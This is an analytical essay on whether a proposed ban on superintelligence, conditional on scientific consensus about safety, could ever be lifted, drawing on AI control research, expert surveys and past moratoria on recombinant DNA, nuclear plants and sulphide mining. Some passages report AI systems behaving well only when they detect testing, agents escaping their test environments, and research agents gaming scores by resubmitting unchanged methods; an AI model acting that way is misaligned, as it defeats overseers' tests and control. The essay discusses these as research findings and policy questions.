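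In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a recorded debate about the Statement, the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark said that the most popular control method fails 92% of the time even in the most optimistic scenario. The paper he co-wrote with Engels and colleagues estimates failure rates from about 48% to 91%, depending on the test, when an AI is 400 points above its overseer on a chess-style rating scale, and generally higher rates for wider gaps. Any of these figures would be alarming, but they describe one family of methods, which the researchers tested by having existing language models play games against each other. Tegmark also said in the debate that people would be much better off building superintelligence safely in 20 years than rushing to build it in three.

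If "uncontrollable" in premise 1 means "uncontrollable in practice", the conclusion no longer follows. Scientists could not truthfully agree that superintelligence was safe while their methods remained this poor, but a later method might work, and then they could agree and a government could lift the ban. Evidence about present methods therefore supports a ban that lasts until somebody finds a better method, which may take decades. Perhaps nobody ever will, but we cannot infer that from the failure rates of today's methods.

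### Perfect control or acceptable risk

Even a convincing proof of premise 1 wouldn't settle what sort of control the Statement requires. Haider argues against "complete control", which she defines as the ability to predict everything an AI will do and ensure it meets its safety requirements in all possible scenarios. Engineers don't have that kind of control over a nuclear power station, and regulators instead ask them to keep the risk acceptably low. According to Engels and colleagues, US rules require the chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 per year.

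The mathematical results are compatible with such a standard. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, in the best case, people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. An arbitrarily small error rate should satisfy any regulator willing to accept any risk at all. Haider himself advises giving up on complete control and working instead on monitoring AI systems and reducing the risk to a manageable level.

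In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, the philosopher Tamlyn Hunt argues that safeguards must be perfect because a superintelligence would exploit any hole in them, however small. That is a good reason to distrust failure rates from ordinary tests, since a one-in-a-million flaw is no longer rare once a clever opponent starts looking for it. But it shows only that the real risk could be much higher than the measured one, not that the real risk must be reduced to zero. Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, told Hunt that in the real world there is no "perfect", only "good enough" and "not good enough".

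Yampolskiy replies that when human existence is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety". The stakes justify a far stricter limit on risk than the one for reactors. But a limit of zero would also rule out research on dangerous viruses, which governments restrict and inspect but do not forbid entirely.

The Statement's wording fits the idea of acceptable risk better, since people call airliners safe even though one occasionally crashes. In the debate, Tegmark compared the rules he wants for superintelligence with those for medicines and reactors, under which a company must show independent experts that the harms are "small enough to be acceptable". He doesn't speak for every signatory, but he helped found the institute that published the Statement.

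The first two premises are hard to make true under the same meaning of "control". If it means perfect control, premise 1 is plausible but premise 2 is probably false. If it means keeping the risk acceptable, premise 2 is true by definition, but nobody has come close to proving premise 1. To show that both are true, someone would have to show that no method could ever reduce the risk to a level that competent scientists would accept. Ellen's argument comes closest, though it is also the hardest of the three to turn into a proof. Its conclusion is that disaster is certain in the end, whereas the conclusion of the other two is only that safety is never certain.

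### When scientists are wrong

Even if premises 1 and 2 are both true, the Statement's condition could still be met, because it requires agreement among scientists, and scientists can agree on something false. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Mathematicians accepted the proof for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error in it. The theorem turned out to be true, but Kempe had not proved it. His proof was short and open to everyone, in the field where checking is most reliable. The case for a superintelligence's safety would probably be much longer, and would depend partly on predictions about how the system will behave outside the laboratory.

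Honest, competent researchers could still reach a false consensus. They might find that a control method works on a series of weaker systems and reasonably, but wrongly, expect it to work on the next one. A capable system might behave well in tests because it can detect that it is being tested. And the people who know a method best will often be those who believed in it enough to spend years on it.

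If premises 1 and 2 are true, any consensus that superintelligence will be built safely is false. The condition can then be met only by mistake, so its only possible effect is to let governments lift the ban when doing so would be disastrous. Because the Statement does not require the consensus to last, each new generation of scientists could make this mistake, and the ban could end even though it should be permanent.

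Scientists might also come to agree that control is impossible. The ban would stay in force with its text unchanged, since the condition would still be unmet. But legislators who left the condition alone would then be choosing a permanent ban, like the rulers who had read Wantzel's proof.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks proof that alignment is impossible would be useful. Nobody wants to build an AI that works against its makers, he says, so the proof would make it easier for everyone to agree not to build dangerous systems. But he sees no strong evidence of impossibility so far. Cleanly stated problems about algorithms are usually solvable within ten years or provably impossible, he says, and early failures to solve one reveal little about how hard it is. Even a proof that the clean versions of alignment are impossible would not rule out alignment.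 He thinks it would suggest a messier problem, which takes more effort but tends to be a long list of fairly easy tasks.

Scientists could all accept that perfect control is impossible and still agree later that the remaining risk was acceptable. Only agreement that the risk can *never* become acceptable would rule out a later consensus on safety, and scientists could be wrong about that too. Yudkowsky notes that calling a problem impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and gives heavier-than-air flight as an example of something people might have dismissed this way. If scientists wrongly gave up on control, the ban could last forever even though premise 1 was false.

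### Repeal and defection

Premise 4 requires no computer science, but it is the hardest of the four to believe. Legislators can repeal a ban, and governments can leave a treaty, without waiting for scientists. A ban can also fail without legally ending. If someone secretly built a superintelligence and it escaped its makers' control, there might be nobody left who could enforce the ban.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who debated Tegmark, doubts that governments could achieve the international cooperation a ban would need. Tegmark thinks self-interest would help, because the Chinese Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it, and American officials are beginning to see a similar threat to their own government. This is plausible as long as governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that thought its engineers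 had solved the problem would have a strong reason to leave the agreement, even if it was mistaken and there was no scientific consensus.

Ellen argues that, given unlimited time, small chances of failure must eventually add up to a loss of control. The same reasoning applies to the ban. If there is a 1% chance each year that legislators will repeal it, it has about a 50% chance of being repealed within 69 years, and it will almost certainly end at some point. The annual chance of repeal might shrink, for instance if people came to see building a superintelligence as they now see owning slaves. But the chance of losing control might shrink too, and Ellen's argument works only if it doesn't.

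### The premises that matter most

The conclusion depends most heavily on premise 4, because legislators could repeal the ban regardless of what anyone has proved about machines. Premise 3 comes next, because without it we can't infer anything from the impossibility of control about what scientists will agree on. Nearly all the technical argument is about premises 1 and 2, but they are neither enough to make the ban permanent nor strictly necessary, since scientists could fail to agree for reasons unrelated to impossibility.

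Whether people believe premise 1 may matter more than whether it is true. If superintelligence is uncontrollable but scientists and governments think otherwise, a false consensus that it is controllable or an impatient legislature could end the ban. If they are firmly convinced that nobody can control it, such a consensus is unlikely, and they have much less reason to repeal the ban or cheat. The ban could then last for a very long time, even if they are wrong.

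## Conditions that could fail even if control is possible

Even if control is possible given enough time, the Statement's ban might never end, because its condition depends on scientists agreeing, and they could fail to agree on something true. The ban might prevent them from getting the decisive evidence, or a stubborn minority might hold out regardless of the evidence. Scientists might also agree without anyone having the authority to declare that they do.

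### Testing what nobody may build

In the November 2025 debate that Shapira hosted, Dean Ball argued that a ban would stop people from finding out whether they still needed it:

1. Nobody can learn whether superintelligence is safe by speculating. Researchers have to build "at least big parts of it" and study them in a constrained setting.
2. The ban forbids them to do that.
3. So governments would have to exempt a specially chosen group.
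4. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel", which could be dangerous in itself.

Ball's worst fear about AI is tyranny, a state run by a few people who control some instrument of force, and he thinks licensing schemes make this more likely. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ball as saying that he would have stayed silent about a plain "never." The "until proven safe" part worries him because he doesn't understand how existing research could proceed under it.

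The Statement would allow more research than Ball suggests. A laboratory could still build a system that beat any human at mathematics, chemistry and programming, as long as it was poor at something such as long-range planning. Ball expects a similar system by about 2030, an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up several sciences and reasons about law better than any person, without the dangers that worry Tegmark. Researchers could learn a great deal from such systems without breaking the ban. A law that combined the Statement's condition with the lower threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill would leave them far less to study, and would have the problem Ball describes.

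A narrower form of his objection still holds. The ban forbids a system that can both plan and hack, which would be harder to control than separate systems that can each do only one. Scientists would have to draw conclusions about the combined system from the separate ones, and they could reasonably disagree about whether to trust those conclusions.

### Drugs, reactors and jet engines

Tegmark answered that other industries already work this way. He wants an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine. AI companies would have to satisfy independent experts, and he expects this to produce safety research. He says drug companies spend heavily on trials because they can't sell anything without them, while the leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety. He also cited nuclear power, where a company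 must show by calculation that the risk of a meltdown is low enough before it may start building.

The drug comparison supports Ball more than Tegmark. A drug company makes its medicine first, then tests it on animals, a few dozen volunteers and eventually thousands of patients. A law on that model would let laboratories build a superintelligence but forbid them to release it, whereas the Statement calls for prohibiting development. There is a good reason for the difference. Unlike a drug, an AI system can get out of its testing environment by itself, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

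Reactor licensing fits the Statement better, because the regulator decides while the reactor is still a design. Nobody could confirm a rate of one meltdown in 10,000 years by testing whole reactors, because 95% confidence would require about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. Engineers instead measure how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and calculate how often enough of them would fail together to cause a meltdown.

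Ball replied that regulators mostly certify components and don't ask anyone to prove a negative, such as that a plane won't crash. He said the Federal Aviation Administration requires positive statements about subsystems, for instance that the materials in a jet engine's turbines meet a technical standard. Tegmark agreed, but thought companies could work out those details themselves as long as they could tell the government how many hours a plane would fly between failures. Ball then asked what the equivalent statements would be for a system that is extremely general by nature.

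Nobody yet has a good way to show that a superintelligence won't cause a catastrophe. Regulators accept a similar claim about nuclear reactors, that meltdowns will be rare, because engineers know how a reactor's parts fail. Engineers could test the equipment around a superintelligence in the same way, including the off switch, the network barriers and the monitoring software, but the neural network itself has no list of parts with known failure rates.

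Even risk calculations based on well-understood parts can be too optimistic. The world's power reactors, not all of them built to the American limit, have run for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years, and at least five have melted down, or about one per 4,000 years of operation. Three of these were side by side at Fukushima, where a single tsunami flooded their backup generators. People multiplying small probabilities can easily leave out a shared cause like that.

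Scientists have occasionally agreed, before running a test, that it wouldn't cause a catastrophe. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe and others did calculations that ruled this out about as well as anyone can prove a negative, and by the first test in July 1945 the physicists in charge were satisfied. Nine years later, scientists at the same laboratory calculated that a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Both groups understood nuclear physics far better than anybody now understands neural networks.

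### What weaker systems can show

Engineers usually organise this kind of evidence into a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines this, in words borrowed from safety engineering, as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Developers start a safety case when a project begins and revise it until they scrap the system, so they could write much of a superintelligence's safety case before building the superintelligence. But safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering depend on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), modern AI lacks all three. The paper offers templates for AI safety cases, but these can only organise evidence that researchers already have.

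Some of the evidence is becoming easier to produce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to repair ten known faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and power-seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for half an hour and looked at the scores, repeating this for up to two days. The best methods reduced all ten faults, held up on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers, though the researchers had at most eight hours each and no chance to revise.

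If results like these continued as models approached the threshold, scientists would have a track record to extrapolate from. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that existing tests can score and left out problems on which human judgement is unreliable, such as supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. They also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. For example, some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance.

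The case for a superintelligence's safety would depend heavily on the problems that Chen and colleagues left out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people judge whether the next is safe. Nobody can safely give an advanced system the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers must instead rely on honesty tests, weaker models and signals from inside the network, and judge how much these reveal. They must also combine results whose errors may have a common cause.

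Using several tests can give much less protection if they can all fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of five tests would miss a dangerous system one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes them all fail together, perhaps because the system recognises tests and behaves well during them. The chance that all five miss the danger rises to about 5%, roughly 5,000 times higher, although each test on its own is only slightly less reliable.

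In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes of this kind. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, an invisible medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light. Physicists gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, but the mistake did no great harm in the meantime. Researchers who wrongly agreed that a superintelligence was safe might not get a chance to correct their mistake. Bowkis and colleagues mainly worry about false confidence, but the same difficulty could also keep the ban in place unnecessarily, because careful scientists who can't tell sound evidence from misleading evidence may refuse to endorse a system that is safe.

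Below the threshold, researchers can test whether a control method works, whether it gets worse as models grow, and how often a weak overseer catches a stronger system misbehaving. They cannot observe how an AI behaves when it could actually overpower the people controlling it, just as a clerk who has never had access to the company's money can't demonstrate that he wouldn't steal it. Extending results from systems that would fail if they rebelled to one that would succeed therefore has to rest on theory.

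A proof about the design could supply part of that theory. In the exchange that Mowshowitz collected, a critic of Ball named Simeon insists that people can prove safety before building. Programmers have done so on a small scale. In 2009 an Australian team finished a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says. The proof took about 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code, and it assumed that the hardware works. A large neural network contains billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and no full specification exists to check them against. It would be more realistic to prove things about the software that limits what the network can reach.

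If theory and weaker systems are not enough, lawmakers could permit a few experiments above the threshold, much as biologists resumed recombinant DNA research under graded precautions in the 1970s. Ball's warning about monopoly applies here, and MIRI's suggested conditions support it because they include a single development project.

Simeon replies that governments ban technologies they consider unsafe, and do so without centralising power. Several countries run their own high-security laboratories for the deadliest viruses, and governments could likewise license more than one group to experiment on superintelligence. But an obedient superintelligence might let its owner dominate everyone else, which a virus laboratory doesn't. Licensing more groups would reduce that danger but add places from which the system could escape. Ball has identified a real drawback of a conditional ban, but without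 any ban the first company to succeed could have the same monopoly with no inspectors.

Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks people can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wants it to be "Not zero, but far lower" than it is now. Scientists could agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about whether it is acceptable, because that isn't purely a scientific question. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of extinction at 1%, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive. About 60 million people already die every year, and a researcher who hopes that superintelligence would prevent many of those deaths might accept a risk that a colleague finds appalling. Lawmakers could remove this source of disagreement by writing a maximum risk into the ban, as regulators do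 for reactors, and asking scientists only whether a design stays below it.

### How broad is "broad"?

Few people would say there was a consensus if a third of experts expected a catastrophe, even though two-thirds is a large majority in politics. A 90% threshold is a more natural reading of "broad" consensus. For comparison, reviews of the climate literature have put agreement on human-caused warming at 97% or higher.

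AI researchers are far from agreement of that kind. The research group AI Impacts conducted its latest large survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%, and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, while 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania adds that the 25th-percentile estimate was 1% and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

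Suppose lawmakers set the maximum risk at 1%, a hundred times the annual limit for damage to a reactor's core. On these figures, between a quarter and a half of the researchers would put the risk from AI at or below 1%.

The most prominent experts are even further apart. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the risk at 0%, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Hinton puts it at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy at almost 100%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers about the danger from self-improving AI. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found a major risk to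 humanity within five years very plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible.

These figures don't show that a consensus could never form. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied, and those at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. More importantly, AI Impacts asked about AI in general, whereas the Statement's condition would apply to a particular proposal with evidence behind it. Someone might give a low estimate because they think superintelligence is a long way off or expect governments to restrict it, and still oppose building it. Someone else might give a high estimate only because nobody has a reliable control method yet.

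Expert estimates of risk can change a lot when the question specifies the precautions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts, covering 24 risks. In a Delphi study, experts usually answer, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that 18 of the risks had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. When they assumed pragmatic precautions, the number fell to five. A similar study could ask about one superintelligence design and one set of safeguards.

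But even strong evidence might not produce 90% agreement. Suppose that there are 1,000 recognised experts and that 120 of them will never agree that anyone will build superintelligence safely. Some of the 120 are certain that control is impossible. Others don't want superintelligence at all, and they know that saying no will keep the ban in force. If the evidence persuades all of the other 880, agreement reaches 88% and the ban stays. More generally, if a share *m* of the field never agrees and a share *q* of the rest does, total agreement is

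(1 − m) × q

If 5% are holdouts, about 95% of everyone else must agree to reach the 90% threshold. If more than 10% are holdouts, no evidence can be enough. For comparison, Portfolio reports that 72% of the AI Impacts respondents wanted more AI safety research. Even that proposal, one of the least controversial in the field, would fall 18 percentage points short of a 90% threshold.

A minority like this might only delay the end of the ban, because holdouts retire. Suppose 3% of the experts leave each year and only 2% of their replacements are holdouts. The holdouts would then fall from 12% of the field to 10% after about seven years, and to 5% after about 40. They could block agreement for ever only if enough newcomers shared their view.

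Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea for half a century. In the 1960s researchers recognised that the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor recorded its spreading, and within about a decade most geologists had accepted the theory. Harold Jeffreys, one of the century's leading geophysicists, rejected it until his death in 1989, but the field reached a consensus without him. Scientists ordinarily consider a question settled without requiring a fixed percentage of them to agree, and a ban that followed their practice wouldn't give 120 people a veto. However, the geologists had measurements that anyone could check, while AI researchers would need evidence almost as convincing about a system that the ban doesn't let them build.

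The condition is that superintelligence *will* be built safely, so the experts would also have to predict whether companies would keep to a safe design, and expertise in machine learning doesn't help much with that. Lawmakers could make it easier for the experts to agree by permitting only that design.

### Who declares the consensus

Someone would have to choose the experts and write the question, and the Statement doesn't say who. Either choice could decide the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A panel drawn from the whole of machine learning might therefore lift a ban that a panel of safety specialists would keep. A self-selected group can differ even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports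 that attendees at a Harvard event put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 50% on average. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the documented weaknesses of expert surveys. The 2024 respondents expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the date was 2098. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

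Ball gave an example of how the outcome could depend on who judges. He wouldn't support a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he wouldn't worry much about the results. He would worry about a panel of union representatives and other interested parties that could also consider jobs and the economy, because it might block a beneficial model. The Statement's "safely and controllably" is closer to the Supreme Court's question, but a panel could easily stretch "safely" to include unemployment.

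Without a named judge, the standard could become stricter or looser over time. An official who lifts the ban too early may share the blame for a catastrophe, but one who keeps it too long will rarely hear from people whom a safe superintelligence would have cured. Asking for another study is therefore safer for the official. Governments that fear losing a race to a rival have the opposite incentive. They could appoint a sympathetic panel and announce a consensus that most researchers would deny.

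Governments have already created a body to judge scientific agreement, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Scientists write its reports, and governments approve the summaries for policymakers line by line. The panel defines its likelihood terms numerically, so "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. A ban on superintelligence could name a similar panel, fix its question in advance, and state how many members must agree. Governments could still pressure its members, but they would find it harder to change the standard unnoticed.

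The ban also requires public buy-in, which might not come even after scientists agree that superintelligence is safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said it is developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. A convincing control method would not address the concern about workers. According to Portfolio, the Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. One reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions.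 Few probably did before they came into use, because people tend to accept new technologies by living with them, which the ban would prevent. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. And the 64% in the Future of Life Institute's own poll who wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe might well accept it once scientists did agree.

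## What became of earlier bans with hard conditions

The charge against the Statement contains two predictions about any ban with a very demanding condition: nobody will ever meet the condition, and so the ban will never end. Scientists, legislators and companies have been adopting such restrictions for half a century. The first prediction has often been right so far, but the second has been much less accurate, because people have repeatedly ended a ban without waiting for its condition to be met.

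### A pause that lasted seven months

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They usually used *Escherichia coli*, a species that also lives in the human gut. If a strain carrying genes from a tumour virus escaped from a laboratory, it might conceivably spread cancer.

On 26 July 1974, *Science* published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter from Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists. They asked researchers everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They proposed to wait until scientists had either "better evaluated" the hazards or developed "adequate methods" of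 stopping the molecules from spreading.

This condition was much easier to meet than the Statement's. Any improvement would count as "better", and meeting either half of the condition was enough, whereas the Statement requires both of its halves. If each half of a condition has an independent 50% chance of being met, there is a 75% chance that at least one is met and a 25% chance that both are.

The pause had no legal force. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end it. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the participants agreed most of the work should go ahead behind physical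 and biological barriers, with stricter barriers for riskier experiments. They continued to defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

It is debatable whether anyone had met the condition by then. The participants admitted that evaluating the hazards had proved "extremely difficult", and they knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outside. They had made more progress on methods. At the meeting they realised that they could engineer strains that hardly multiply outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Those strains were still in development, but the participants expected to have them soon and were relying on them. Many also wanted to get back to the experiments.

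The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines for its own laboratories and grant-holders. When it announced the guidelines on 23 June 1976, NIH described them as stricter than Asilomar's, and said the original moratorium was to last until an international meeting could consider the hazards (NIH, 1976). The scientists could meet that condition just by holding the meeting. Within two years, NIH had thus replaced the letter's condition with an easier one in its official account, apparently without objection.

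The scientists' optimism turned out to be justified. In 1979, for instance, researchers reported that DNA from a mouse virus was far less infectious inside *E. coli* than the virus was on its own. NIH had begun relaxing its rules the year before. But these tests came after the pause had ended. This is the only case here in which people lifted a restriction because they thought they had met its condition, and they interpreted the condition generously, before much of the evidence was available.

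### California's fifty-year wait

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and in 1976 the United States had nowhere to put it permanently. California's legislature responded by barring new nuclear plants. Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2* gives the current text, which keeps the bar in place until the state's Energy Commission finds that the federal government has approved "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". A companion section sets a similar condition about reprocessing spent fuel. The law exempted four reactors already under construction.

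The law settles several questions that the Statement leaves open. It makes the Energy Commission the judge, defines disposal as permanent, and specifies that no disposal site has to be available when the commission makes its finding. The legislature then has 100 legislative days to review the finding, and either house can reject it by majority vote. If the commission reconsiders and reaches the same conclusion, the two houses can overrule it only by passing a statute.

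The utility Pacific Gas & Electric challenged the law in court. Under the Atomic Energy Act, only the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission may regulate the safety of reactors, so a state could not ban them for being dangerous. California argued that its concern was cost, since a utility with nowhere to send its waste could not know what a reactor would eventually cost to run. On 20 April 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. The decision surprised many observers, according to an abstract of the law professor Tarlock's *California Need Not Go Nuclear*.

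Justice Byron White, who wrote the Court's opinion, declined to look for a hidden motive behind the economic one. Many Californians feared reactor accidents, and the legislature had passed the law shortly before voters rejected a stricter initiative on reactor safety. People can support a conditional ban for reasons that have little to do with its condition. If the federal government opened a waste site, a Californian who worries about meltdowns would be no happier about a new reactor, and could press the legislature to reject the commission's finding.

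A June 2026 analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, *AB 2647* (2026), reports that neither the Energy Commission nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has ever found that an approved means of disposing of spent nuclear fuel exists. The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose a site under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but lawsuits, technical problems, mismanagement and rising costs have delayed the project ever since.

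Yet the condition doesn't seem impossible to meet. Finland has dug a repository for spent fuel about 400 metres underground. In the United States the obstacles have been at least as much political as technical, since Nevada, which has no nuclear power plants, has fought for decades against taking other states' waste. California's ban puts almost no pressure on the people who could meet its condition. A utility that wants to build a reactor cannot dig a national repository, and federal officials lose little if California has no new reactors. A ban on superintelligence would be better designed in this respect, because the companies that want to build it could at least pay for research into controlling it.

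Even so, the Californian ban is under pressure. In early 2026 Assemblymember Lisa Calderon proposed to exempt any reactor with a design licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Davis Vanguard, 2026). The waste condition would have stayed in law but no longer applied to most new reactors. The exemption failed, and her bill was changed to provide for a study instead. It became law on 30 September, and the study is due by January 2028 (CalMatters, *AB 2647*, 2026).

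A study is a small step, but Calderon says the state's energy agencies left new nuclear plants out of their 2021 forecasts because of the moratorium, so it had discouraged officials even from working out what the state was giving up. Lawmakers' priorities have also changed. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that they now worry much less about storing spent fuel than about meeting the state's 2045 clean-energy target.

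### Six other states stop waiting

Other states adopted similar laws. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) distinguishes outright bans from laws that require the legislature's approval, a public referendum, or a permanent federal repository for waste. Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its moratorium, in 2016, followed by Kentucky in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. Illinois lifted the last part of its ban at the start of 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* notes, and New Jersey's governor signed a repeal on 8 April.

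Five of these six states had barred new reactors until there was a federally approved way to dispose of the waste, and all five dropped that condition while the country still had no permanent repository. In Montana, the sixth, a 1978 initiative had required voters to approve each new plant, and legislators ended that requirement although no plant had won a vote.

The repealed laws had lasted from 26 years in West Virginia to 53 years in New Jersey. New Jersey had required a waste disposal method approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* and the trade press treated this standard as a de facto moratorium, and Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026) calls it outdated and impossible to meet. The new law instead requires safe storage that complies with federal rules, which reactor operators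 already provide on site. According to FOX 5 New York's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants*, lawmakers called the old standard "an obsolete and artificial barrier", and the governor said the state needed more energy to bring prices down.

So the legislators kept a condition about nuclear waste, but changed it to one that companies could meet. Lawmakers tired of waiting for a consensus on superintelligence could similarly replace "scientists agree that it will be done safely and controllably" with "the developer has an approved monitoring plan", and describe this as updating an old law.

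About ten years ago, at least 16 states restricted new reactors, according to Canary Media. Six have since ended their restrictions. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, counts eight states that still have theirs, World Nuclear News reports. Connecticut has loosened its law, and New York still restricts new reactors on part of Long Island. If these are the same 16 states, they repealed a little under 5% of the remaining restrictions each year on average.

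A steady 5% a year would be misleading, though, because nobody repealed any of these laws for about four decades, and then the repeals came close together. In 2015, an observer could reasonably have called the laws permanent. The waste problem was much the same in 2026, but people wanted the electricity more. R Street Institute's *State and Local Permitting Restrictions on Nuclear Power* attributes the change to demand for cleaner power and a better public understanding of nuclear safety. A ban on superintelligence could likewise look secure for a generation and then be repealed when a war, a recession or a pandemic makes the technology more attractive.

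Among the laws that survive, Oregon's is closest in form to the Statement, because it requires both a federal repository and approval in a statewide vote. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Moratoriums 101* also links Minnesota's moratorium to the lack of a repository, but the Department of Energy describes it as an outright ban, and the 1994 statute contains no condition for lifting it. The difference in wording has so far had no practical effect on companies that wanted to build a reactor in either state.

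### Wisconsin's search for a clean mine

Sulphide ores contain copper, zinc and other metals. When miners expose the rock to air and water, it can produce sulphuric acid, which dissolves the metals and carries them into rivers and wells. The Wisconsin Legislature's *1997 Wisconsin Act 171*, enacted on 22 April 1998, required any company wanting to mine such ore to show first that somebody else had done it cleanly.

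An applicant had to show that a mine in a sulphide ore body in the United States or Canada had operated for at least ten years, and been closed for at least ten, without polluting ground or surface water. The state's Department of Natural Resources had to verify the claim. Environmental groups understood this to mean that one mine had to pass both tests, which would take at least 20 years. But the department softened the condition before anyone had met it. It decided that an applicant could name two mines, one for each test, according to the Sierra Club's *History and background*.

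Supporters of repeal pointed to the Flambeau mine, a copper and gold mine in northern Wisconsin. According to LexBlog, it operated only from about 1993 to 1997, so it could not have passed the ten-year operating test. It might have served as the example of a closed mine, but even that was disputed, because monitoring after the closure found elevated copper levels.

Regulators never finally determined that an applicant had met the requirements of Wisconsin's mining moratorium, and critics called the law a de facto ban, as Wisconsin Public Radio's *Gov. Walker Signs Bill Lifting Mining Moratorium* (2017) reports. The best-known application, for a zinc and copper mine near Crandon, ended in 2003 when two Native American tribes bought the site.

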